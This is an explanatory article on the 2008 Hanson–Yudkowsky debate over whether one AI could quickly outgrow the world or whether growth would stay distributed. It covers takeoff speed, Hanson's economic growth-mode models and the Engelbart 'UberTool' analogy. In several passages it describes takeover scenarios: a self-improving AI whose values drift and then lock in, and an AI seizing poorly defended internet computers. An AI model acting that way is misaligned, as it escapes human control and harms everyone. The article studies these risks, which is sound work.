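# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: would one AI outgrow the world, or would growth stay spread out?

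## What was argued in 2008, and by whom

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was a long exchange of blog posts, most from November and December 2008, about what would happen when machines became as intelligent as people. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, both expected machine minds to eventually surpass human ones. They disagreed about whether a single AI, built by one small project, could go from obscurity to more power than the rest of the world combined before anyone else caught up. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious danger, while Hanson thought it was very unlikely and expected the gains to spread through an economy of many competing firms and machines.

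Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, which was mainly about errors in human judgment. Hanson taught at George Mason University in Virginia. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but in this debate he relied mostly on the work of economists who study growth. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded. His concern there was "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free ebook, collects 55 posts from the exchange: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests. The guest posts, two by Carl Shulman and one by the economist James Miller, are about whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a scanned human brain.

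### When, how fast, how local

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far more capable. The term conflates when the transition begins, how long it takes, and how local it is. In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of everyone else, whereas in distributed growth the whole field speeds up and the gains are spread across many parties who compete and trade.

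The debate was mostly about locality, meaning whether growth would be concentrated in one AI or spread across the world. The two differed somewhat on timing. Hanson accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades off, and he guessed that brain emulation would come first, in two to six decades. He understood Yudkowsky to expect hand-coded AI within the next few decades. They were closer on speed than one might expect from a debate, because Hanson also expected fast growth. He had argued that the next jump in the world's growth rate, if it resembled earlier ones such as farming and industry, would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. Even if it doubled only monthly, the economy would grow about four thousand times larger in a year.

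Speed still affects how likely a takeoff is to be local. At a live debate in 2011, an audience member asked whether a local takeoff would be more likely if AI went more quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Both men said yes, provided everything else kept its old pace. Hanson stressed that condition, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. If machines improve by one percent a day and everyone gets each improvement the same day, the machines are nearly 38 times better after a year, but no one is ahead. Hanson would call a takeoff local if one group doubled its ability without inputs from anyone else.

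Locality also leaves open whether a dominant AI would have good values, as an early misunderstanding over the word "friendly" shows. On 16 November 2008, in "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that make one competitor more or less likely to dominate the rest, and treated such dominance as what made an innovation unfriendly. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's values and final behaviour, so a mind far stronger than any other could be perfectly friendly if it wanted the right things. He said the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson reworded the disputed sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own.

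In the debate, "foom" meant the extreme case, in which one AI becomes far more capable than everything around it within hours to weeks. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described the idea in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a better one still, and so on. When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea, Yudkowsky pointed to Good.

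Yudkowsky gave his own definition on 11 December 2008 in "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions. He described an AI under development reaching a point where it can strongly improve itself and keep doing so. The improvements set off further improvements until the AI is working near the limits of its hardware, and its capability rises enormously. He put the starting point at the level of a mind that could write its own textbooks on AI theory, or probably well before that. The middle part of this process, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements, is recursive self-improvement.

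Yudkowsky's definition sets no deadline, but he expected a fast foom because of how many computing steps fit into a given time. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week, about 10¹⁷ in two years and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky called the whole range from a week to a century a narrow window. He seems to have reasoned that the natural pace of the process could lie almost anywhere on the scale, so it would be unlikely to fall in the range that people experience as gradual. This argument works only if computation sets the pace. An AI that had to wait for experiments or new hardware would progress on something like a human timescale.

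Yudkowsky said the core of his argument would hold even if the foom took two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this was still a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of."

The day before, Hanson had described the claim in much starker terms, as an AI that grows in roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He put the growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, which is one doubling about every three hours. He reasoned that the world's population outnumbers one person by about ten orders of magnitude, so a machine able to beat everyone must be about that much more capable than one person, and it presumably starts far below one person. Yudkowsky rejected the timetable.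 He imagined some number of years to bring the AI to its critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), and further orders after that. So the "one week" often attached to his side comes partly from Hanson's summary, which Yudkowsky corrected at the time.

### From the first posts to the ebook

Hanson had been writing about jumps in economic growth, and on 23 June 2008 Yudkowsky replied with what he called a "down payment" on his views. Yudkowsky described a mind's power, which he called optimization power, as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Hanson answered, and the debate then paused until November.

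Hanson reopened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company that plans to improve its own tools in private until it can dominate most industries, and he asked what could persuade an investor to believe in it. Six days later he set out what he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed on, and said it was up to Yudkowsky to show why anyone should expect a suddenly superpowerful AI. Impatient for an answer, he wrote Yudkowsky's argument himself in "AI Go Foom" and asked whether he had it right. In his summary, a machine should improve faster than a brain because it can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, which a brain in practice cannot do. The faster-growing system eventually wins, wherever it starts. With a large enough difference in growth rates, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to taking over the world.

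Yudkowsky did not quite accept this. In his own version, which he admitted he had written in a rush, he took curves that fit the past record of evolution, brains and science, and applied them to an AI that puts much of its output back into its own ability to improve. He claimed the result would be either a flat line or a foom, depending on which side of a threshold the AI fell. The posts continued, often daily, until mid-December, by which time Hanson was complaining that when he looked for the core of the argument there was "just not much there".

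The ebook is not a fully reliable guide to the order of events. It dates "AI Go Foom" to 10 November, but Hanson opens that post by quoting his own words of 18 November, so he cannot have published it before then. It also places the two posts from June in chapters 11 and 12, after ten chapters of posts from November. *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Haggstrom, 2013), a statistician's review, notes that the arrangement sometimes gives up chronology for logical flow. Some wording changed as well. Yudkowsky's June post is called "Optimization and the Singularity" in the list of original posts in the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, but "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in the ebook. By then "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky joked about a better name for his employer, the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions."

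He made that joke on 29 June 2011, when the two men debated the question in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. (LessWrong's chronology gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but that Wednesday was the 29th.) Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, recorded the motion, which was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Each had about five minutes to open, and they spent the rest of the ninety minutes arguing with each other and taking questions from the audience.

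Before the debate 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards 32 voted for and 33 against, and the moderator gave the win to Hanson because his side had lost seven votes and Yudkowsky's had lost thirteen. It is hard to read much into this, because both sides shrank, the moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson wrote afterwards that contrarians usually "win" such debates. The motion was also weaker than foom. Hanson told the audience that early farmers had split the gains about evenly with neighbours who copied them, and that Edinburgh was at the start of the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. Someone could vote for the motion because they expected AI pioneers to do much better than Edinburgh, without believing that a machine in a basement would overrun everyone in a few weeks.

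Hanson restated his position in a February 2013 post. Yudkowsky's institute published the ebook later that year, with a transcript of the Jane Street event, a summary of the whole dispute by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote about the subject again in a 2014 post.

### What they agreed on, and the odds

In "Setting the Stage" (18 November 2008), Hanson listed many points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would be a development of "almost unprecedented impact and risk", worth thinking about already. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. People might write it directly, using a few big insights and many little ones, or emulate real brains. Some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson also thought they agreed that mathematics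 and deep insight can beat trend-fitting and crude analogy, and that long historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so. Finally, he thought they agreed that many people say silly things about the subject, and that it is better to ignore these than to believe the opposite.

An economist writing about the ebook for Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in a decentralized way. He was surprised, though, that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Haggstrom found Yudkowsky somewhat more persuasive through most of the book, but said he did not know who was right.

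According to Hanson, the largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%."

The second figure is a minimum, and it is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, not a number Yudkowsky gave. In the reply printed in the ebook, Yudkowsky didn't address the number and discussed Good instead. By 2011 he was telling the Jane Street audience that there was very strong reason to expect a localized intelligence explosion, which seems to imply odds well above one in ten. The event being estimated requires a hand-coded AI as well as a sudden and local rise, so anyone who expects emulation to come first will give it lower odds for that reason alone. Hanson did expect that, but he described the difference over emulation as modest,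 so it cannot account for a gap of ten times or more. Most of the gap has to come from disagreement about whether one project could pull so far ahead.

Hanson said repeatedly that even a 1% chance of losing control of the world was worth somebody's time. He told the Jane Street audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that he was glad to have him working on the problem. In a December 2008 comment, he objected that people who overestimate this scenario will give too little attention to other important ones. Yudkowsky worried about what would happen if the scenario came true with nobody prepared. In his default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that changes itself haphazardly. Its values drift as it does so, and it then becomes capable enough to lock them in permanently.

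## Growth modes: the economic record as a guide to the next jump

Hanson expected the economy to jump one day to doubling every week to month. This forecast came from work he began in 1998, when he started fitting curves to estimates of the world economy's size over the last two million years. He found a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, and asked what one more jump would look like if it resembled the others. He brought the answer into the debate in June 2008 with a post called "Outside View of the Singularity". An outside view is a forecast from the record of similar past cases, while an inside view starts from the causes at work in the present case.

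### Two million years of output

The full model is in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper revised until December 2000. It uses estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) had estimated this back to a million BC from population figures. He assumed that poor populations grow faster when people have more to live on, so he could roughly infer income per person from population growth. For the period since 1800, he also multiplied output per person by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for goods that hadn't existed before.

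Hanson kept DeLong's preferred series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, he replaced some forty-year-old guesses with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points, two of which cover almost the whole hunting era.

Hanson first tried adding up exponential curves with different starting sizes and doubling times. A fast-growing term can be negligible for hundreds of thousands of years and then overtake the others. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, and their doubling times were about 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The best single hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year term. It seemed to be there only because industry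 arrived gradually, while a plain sum of exponentials makes every transition fairly quick.

His preferred version therefore uses a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. It combines an old mode of size x and a new one of size y into a total of (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. At a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. At very large a, the total is almost exactly the larger of the two, and growth switches almost instantly. As a falls towards zero, the changeover lengthens without limit.

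The economy's growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the power a determines how early the new mode has a noticeable effect on it. Suppose the new term is a tenth the size of the old one. The new mode's weight is then 9% if a = 1, 0.4% if a = 2.4 (Hanson's fitted value for the arrival of farming), and 45% if a = 0.094 (his value for industry).

Two activities are substitutes when more of one displaces the other, and complements when more of one makes the other more useful. Hanson took farming to be mostly a substitute for hunting, since both needed the same land and labour. In that case, farming barely affects total growth until it is nearly as big as hunting, and then quickly takes over. He thought industry and farming were closer to complements, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial technology. With complements,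 growth starts to rise early and keeps rising for a long time.

The fitted CES model has three economic modes. Hanson placed the growth of animal brains before them as a reference, although brain size is not a measure of output.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 doublings of brain size |
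| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 155 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 245 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | over 590-fold by 2000 |

Nobody has measured the 6.3-year doubling time in the last row. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he explained the gap by saying that the transition to industry was only partly complete. Hal Finney (2000), a programmer who commented on a draft that March, was puzzled that it had industry beginning to dominate only in 2019, which implied that the old economy was still larger than the industrial one.

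By May, Hanson had accepted that the labels "farming" and "industry" were not quite literal, since much of the non-farming economy would have to belong to the old mode. He suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. As evidence, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He called this evidence weak, and it leaves some doubt about what the third mode is.

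### How fast, and when

The extrapolation assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each speed-up in the table gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

The dates are much less precise. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode would come in 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson illustrated such a change with a transition that first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy in this example has grown by a larger factor than it did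 between two million BC and 2040.

Hanson's forecast seems to have narrowed over the years mostly because he changed how he counted the Industrial Revolution. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message he sent in June 1998, put the next doubling time at between one month and four years, with the change coming within 50 years or so. The sum of four exponentials gives nearly the same range, with doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The slow end comes from the two small recent speed-ups, into and out of the puzzling 58-year mode. The CES formula treats everything since farming as one long transition, which removes those speed-ups and the slow forecasts based on them.

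By 2008, in an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum called *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson put the economy's doubling time after the next transition at a week to a month. He wrote that growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. If it were as abrupt as the transition to farming, the change would be even faster.

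These numbers are slightly inconsistent. The article gives the current doubling time as 15 years, and dividing that by 60 and 250 gives about three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from roughly the 6.3 years in the older paper. The difference hardly matters for whether the change would be dramatic, but it shows that the top speed depends on a growth rate the world has never reached.

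Hanson tested the model against history by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version forecast only 22-fold, because it put the changeover to industry around 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than the timing of transitions. This is a decent test of whether the curve can follow a transition that has already begun, but a poor test of his forecast of one that hasn't started.

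Growth since 2000 has been considerably slower than the CES model's fit implies. The model gives the two modes equal weight in 2020, so the economy should then be growing at half the new mode's rate, doubling every 12 or 13 years. The economist David Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. DeLong's allowance for new goods makes the series Hanson used grow faster than ordinary statistics, which probably explains some of the shortfall but not all of it.

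A fitted curve also doesn't explain what would cause the next jump. In the 2008 article Hanson argued that the cause would have to affect nearly everything. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy. Replacing human labour was the obvious candidate, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines able to do most mental work would be much quicker to produce than trained workers, and their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Faster growth would in turn put more money into improving computers.

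Hanson was less certain than some of these passages suggest. In the May 2000 version of the paper he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century if the pattern held. He changed this to "could see" in the December text, and in the final abstract he wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode. In the opening of the magazine article he expected an upheaval more dramatic than farming or industry, but in his last draft he had written only that one just as dramatic "may" follow. In a November 2008 comment he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the past series would not carry over to the next event.

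### From growth rates to who gains

In his June 2008 posts, Hanson argued against a single AI taking over by adding a claim about inequality to the growth record. He said that each transition had left a smaller gap between those who began it and everyone else, so the next should leave a smaller gap still. Other apes could not copy what made humans successful, but hunters living near farmers could take up farming and share in the gains. Industry spread further, in his view because innovations had become easier to copy and trade.

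Whether one AI would outgrow the world or growth would stay spread out needs separate evidence, because a curve of world output doesn't show who produced it. A new kind of production that started at a thousandth of the world economy and doubled every two weeks would be as large as the rest of the economy after ten doublings, or twenty weeks. The curve would look the same whether one company owned all of the new production or a million firms shared it.

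Hanson's own account of how growth modes begin allows for a small group outgrowing the rest. He described a new sector growing inside the old economy at a faster rate, too small to show up in the total until late. Farming populations, for example, had been growing for several thousand years before farming dominated. In the 2008 article, a few of the world's four million people settled down, and their communities, which may have included many converts, soon made up most of the world's population. The article also predicts "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects" among emulated workers, because investors would make huge numbers of copies of a few productive minds. Hanson evidently expected the next transition to be very unequal in some respects, though perhaps not between firms or countries.

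The inequality trend rests on about three cases, and the winners are of different kinds (a species, a set of farming peoples and a group of industrial nations). The trend also has to hold despite much faster growth, which makes any given head start a bigger advantage. If a country industrialises 50 years ahead of its neighbours and doubles its output every 15 years while theirs stands still, it grows about ten times larger relative to them. A firm six months ahead in a mode that doubles every two weeks would grow about eight thousand times larger. To limit the gap to a factor of ten, rivals would have to catch up in less than seven weeks.

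So Hanson's conclusion requires copying to speed up about as much as growth does. That may well happen, since information moves faster than it did in 1800, and he gives his reasons for expecting it in the later posts about why innovations spread. But the growth modes are not evidence for it, because they only describe how fast the whole economy grows.

### Separate modes or one long acceleration

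Others see no separate modes in the same history. They think growth has sped up more or less continuously, because a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger again. A simple version makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy raised to some power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

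This kind of curve was notorious well before Hanson's paper. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette analysed population and economic output together and put the critical date at 2052, plus or minus ten years.

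Roodman did the most careful version for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and let random shocks such as epidemics alter the later path, instead of treating them as errors around a fixed curve. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In his model, the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance of never reaching it was about one in 10⁶⁹.

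Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look. He didn't believe output would become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. But he thought growth might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse after destroying something it depends on, such as natural resources.

Both models need figures for ancient times, which are very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources and found very little support for continuous acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thought a single change in growth around the Industrial Revolution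 fitted the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

Garfinkel was arguing against the hyperbola, but his complaint applies to Hanson too, because DeLong's series uses the same population figures from 10,000 BC onwards. These come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their early numbers in a passage that Roodman quotes in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The 1.7% average error of Hanson's preferred fit measures only the distance between his curve and these guesses, which could easily be wrong by half.

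Hanson conceded in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on early farmers and everyone before them were "pretty poor", and he proposed a test from archaeology. If his model is right, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He counted findings against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago in his favour. But the 2000 paper had farming arriving much more abruptly than industry, while the post assumed that the two transitions were about equally smooth. The theory is hard to test with archaeology because it can accommodate either pattern.

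In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought this removed only one piece of evidence for the continuous view. He argued that a model with three exponentials ought to fit better because it has more parameters, and that people took it seriously mainly because of a folk belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. He added that the three-exponential model fits the years after 1500 terribly. The data are tolerable only for that period, when growth clearly did keep accelerating for several centuries. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives 600 years for the doubling that ended around 1570, and about 200, 100, 40 and 40 years for the next four.

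Hanson's CES version avoids the worst of this problem because it lets the industrial transition last for centuries. But a transition that stretches from before 1700 to after 2020 is hard to distinguish from a continuous acceleration. The same list of doublings is also awkward for Christiano's side. The fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. A pure hyperbola should not slow down like that, whereas a mode with a steady growth rate allows for it more easily.

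The two sides ended up closer than they began. Garfinkel said that if growth wasn't hyperbolic, it was most likely messy, with a rough upper limit on growth in each era. This is a looser idea than Hanson's clean exponentials. He thought sudden transitions and noisy acceleration were about equally plausible. Roodman, commenting on the same post, accepted that growth may well speed up in episodes. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as the 1820 figure.

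Roodman pointed out, though, that growth in separate modes could still lead to a singularity. If each new mode is a hundred times faster than the last and arrives after a similar number of doublings, the second mode from now could begin within days of the first, and the economy could then double in seconds. Hanson had projected only one more jump, partly because he thought growth would hit physical limits within a few decades of it.

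The choice between the models matters less to a forecaster than the argument over it suggests. Holden Karnofsky compared them in *A note on historical economic growth* because his own case for a transformative century had relied on continuous acceleration. He found that both imply a dramatic speed-up this century and physical limits not long after, although Hanson's model might delay the limits into the next century. He thought Hanson's model was the less straightforward extrapolation because he saw no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and he said his conclusions would be somewhat weaker if they depended on it. A comment on *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022) similarly objected that even if the modes are real, there is extremely little information about the time between them.

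The models do differ in how much warning we would have of faster growth. With continuous acceleration, growth should pass through 5% and 10% a year before going higher. In Hanson's model, a jump can come after a long period of no apparent change, as farming did.

The historical dispute doesn't appear to have moved much since then. Roodman posted his paper to a preprint server in May 2026 with the text still dated June 2020. More recently, some economists have questioned whether steady growth is exponential at all. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Across countries and periods, they found that it rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth gradually falls. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, had described productivity in the distant past as a series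 of straight lines, each with a different yearly increase. The breaks between the lines fit Hanson's account better than a hyperbola does, but between breaks productivity grows far more slowly than his exponentials imply.

Forecasts of explosive growth from AI now rely less on curves fitted to ancient economic output. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021) starts from the fact that output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. One explanation is that more output once led to more people, whose ideas raised output further, and that this feedback loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Machines that can do researchers' work might restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of them.

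## Tools that improve tools: why one team should not pull far ahead

Hanson's second argument against a single dominant AI is about how innovations build on each other, and it doesn't depend on the growth record. People use tools to make other tools. Some tools improve one another in a loop, and if the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

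### The firm that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson reopened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool. In the opening post of the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky, UberTool plans to spend millions privately developing a set of tools that improve one another. It would sell a few minor patents at most and use everything else to make its own tool developers more productive. It would emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. The reward would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the chance was even that high.

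Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains or human brains. He thought farming, which was on Hanson's list of such inventions, set too low a standard. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in the plan wouldn't do that.

The next day, Hanson named the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the person he thought had come closest to trying it. Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. He then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, including the first computer mouse shown in public, video conferencing, email and hypertext (linked text of the kind the web now uses). Engelbart never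 suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought it had everything the UberTool plan called for, and asked what odds of a takeover would have been reasonable.

Engelbart's team didn't come close to displacing anyone. By Hanson's account, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson didn't think the team had missed a key idea, and he doubted that seeing modern software would have helped it much. Tools need a few big insights, but also "thousands of small insights" that usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. A team working in private gives up most of that community. Hanson then asked why anyone should find a small team of AI minds, or a single one, more plausible than UberTool.

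The failure of Engelbart's team is weak evidence because it is a single case and the team ran out of money. A reader commenting on the original post at Overcoming Bias thought the team's weak point was probably business sense. The team had expected people to give up the ordinary keyboard for a one-handed one on which they pressed several keys at once. Hanson's broader claim seems stronger, since he couldn't recall any small team that had suddenly gained great power through rapidly improving tools. Another reader suggested IBM and AT&T as candidates, but noted that it had once been illegal in the United States to connect another company's telephone to AT&T's network, which is a legal advantage rather than one gained by improving tools.

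### What the mouse did not improve

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's team could not have pulled far ahead, but for a different reason. He was baffled at first that Hanson had chosen the inventor of the mouse, but the comparison made more sense to him after he read the early parts of the 1962 paper and saw that Engelbart had meant computers to make people smarter. His short answer was that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough." The mouse made it easier for people to work with their ideas, but it didn't change the brains that produced the ideas. Yudkowsky wrote that there might have been "a situation on our hands" if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

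He illustrated this with the typewriter. Suppose Engelbart overestimates tenfold how much of the mental work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter. He expects cutting and pasting text to make writers 20% more productive, but it makes them only 2% more productive. The hard part of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, which the brain does through processes that neither the writer nor the software can access. An even smaller gain carries over to designing the next tool, so the improvements soon die out.

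A private firm gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% arrives at the same pace as before, and rivals get it too. Yudkowsky concluded that a team like Engelbart's could give its own people a 10% boost or sell that boost to everyone, but couldn't use it to beat a world with a thousand times as many brains.

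Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's 10% figure, asking whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when everything people learn to change makes it easier to improve other things. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant 10% as a generous estimate of how much smarter the tools made people. He said office work didn't count because its gains don't go into making better tools, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

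That may be true of the mouse, but it is harder to believe of computers in general. A reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out that nobody could lay out a chip with two billion transistors without the previous generation of chips, and suggested that the world's computing infrastructure was the real UberTool. If so, the feedback loop was strong, but it ran through an entire industry and no single firm could keep it to itself. This counts against Yudkowsky's low estimate of the feedback but supports the conclusion he and Hanson shared about Engelbart.

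Yudkowsky thought UberTool would be held back by human labour it couldn't automate, so he expected a different result if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work now done outside the firm. On Hanson's account, such a mind would remove only part of the obstacle, because many of the small insights that improve tools come from people using them. An AI company might replace outside builders with thousands of copies of its AI, but it would have more trouble getting the insights of outside users without selling them anything.

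### What decides how far the winner leads

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson considered the question more generally by imagining several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed 15 factors that affect how much better the best product will be than the others.

The gap between the leading firm and its rivals tends to be larger if the firms start with unequal resources, if winning one round helps a firm win the next, or if the first to arrive can easily seize and defend something valuable. It also tends to be larger when firms spend more time and money before anyone compares the results, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Adding competitors puts the best firm further ahead of the average but closer to the second best. How much the gap matters depends on how much customers care about quality, whether they all want the product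 others use, and whether their needs vary enough for every firm to find a niche.

Ties between the firms also affect how far one can pull ahead. If they buy parts from one another, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. If information leaks, rivals can copy the best design, which is easier if they already use the same standards. Patents and other legal barriers may prevent such copying, while antitrust law may stop a winner from pulling too far ahead. Firms that own shares in one another lose less when another firm wins, so they are more tolerant of a large gap but also more willing to share information.

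Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added factors that he thought would make AI different. One was how differently the competitors are built. Another, which he called recursivity, was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought these two, together with the way self-improvement compounds, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also expected Engelbart to be more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to share their work. He added that many people can use the same good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

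Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but he wasn't sure what "recursivity" meant. He also didn't see why success should compound more for AIs than for human teams that build tools. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed almost completely about what matters, but their original dispute remained almost unchanged.

### How innovations leaked

Hanson thought farming and industry left smaller gaps mainly because information leaked, and that shared standards had made leaks easier. At the other extreme, our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other. He had published figures for the later transitions in June 2008, in *History of Transition Inequality* on Overcoming Bias.

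| Transition | What the first movers gained | What others could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Life | All known life descends from one form | Apparently nothing |
| Humans | At most a few thousand people, at several bottlenecks, were the ancestors of nearly everyone alive | Other apes could not copy the change in the brain |
| Farming | Invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of later populations in Europe, Africa and Bali | Locals learned the techniques fast enough to survive |
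| Industry | Western Europeans, 18% of the world in 1500, are probably the ancestors of no more than half of people today | Much of the technology spread by trade and imitation |

Hanson put the gain from industry at less than 2.5-fold. Dividing half by 18% gives a figure nearer 2.8, but the difference doesn't change the ranking. The choice of measure matters much more. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in output than in descendants, and a reader at Overcoming Bias objected that the inequality that matters is in power. European states ruled much of the world by 1900 without outbreeding it. Measured by power, the gains from industry look a good deal more unequal than in the table, although the people who lost out survived and many of their countries later industrialised.

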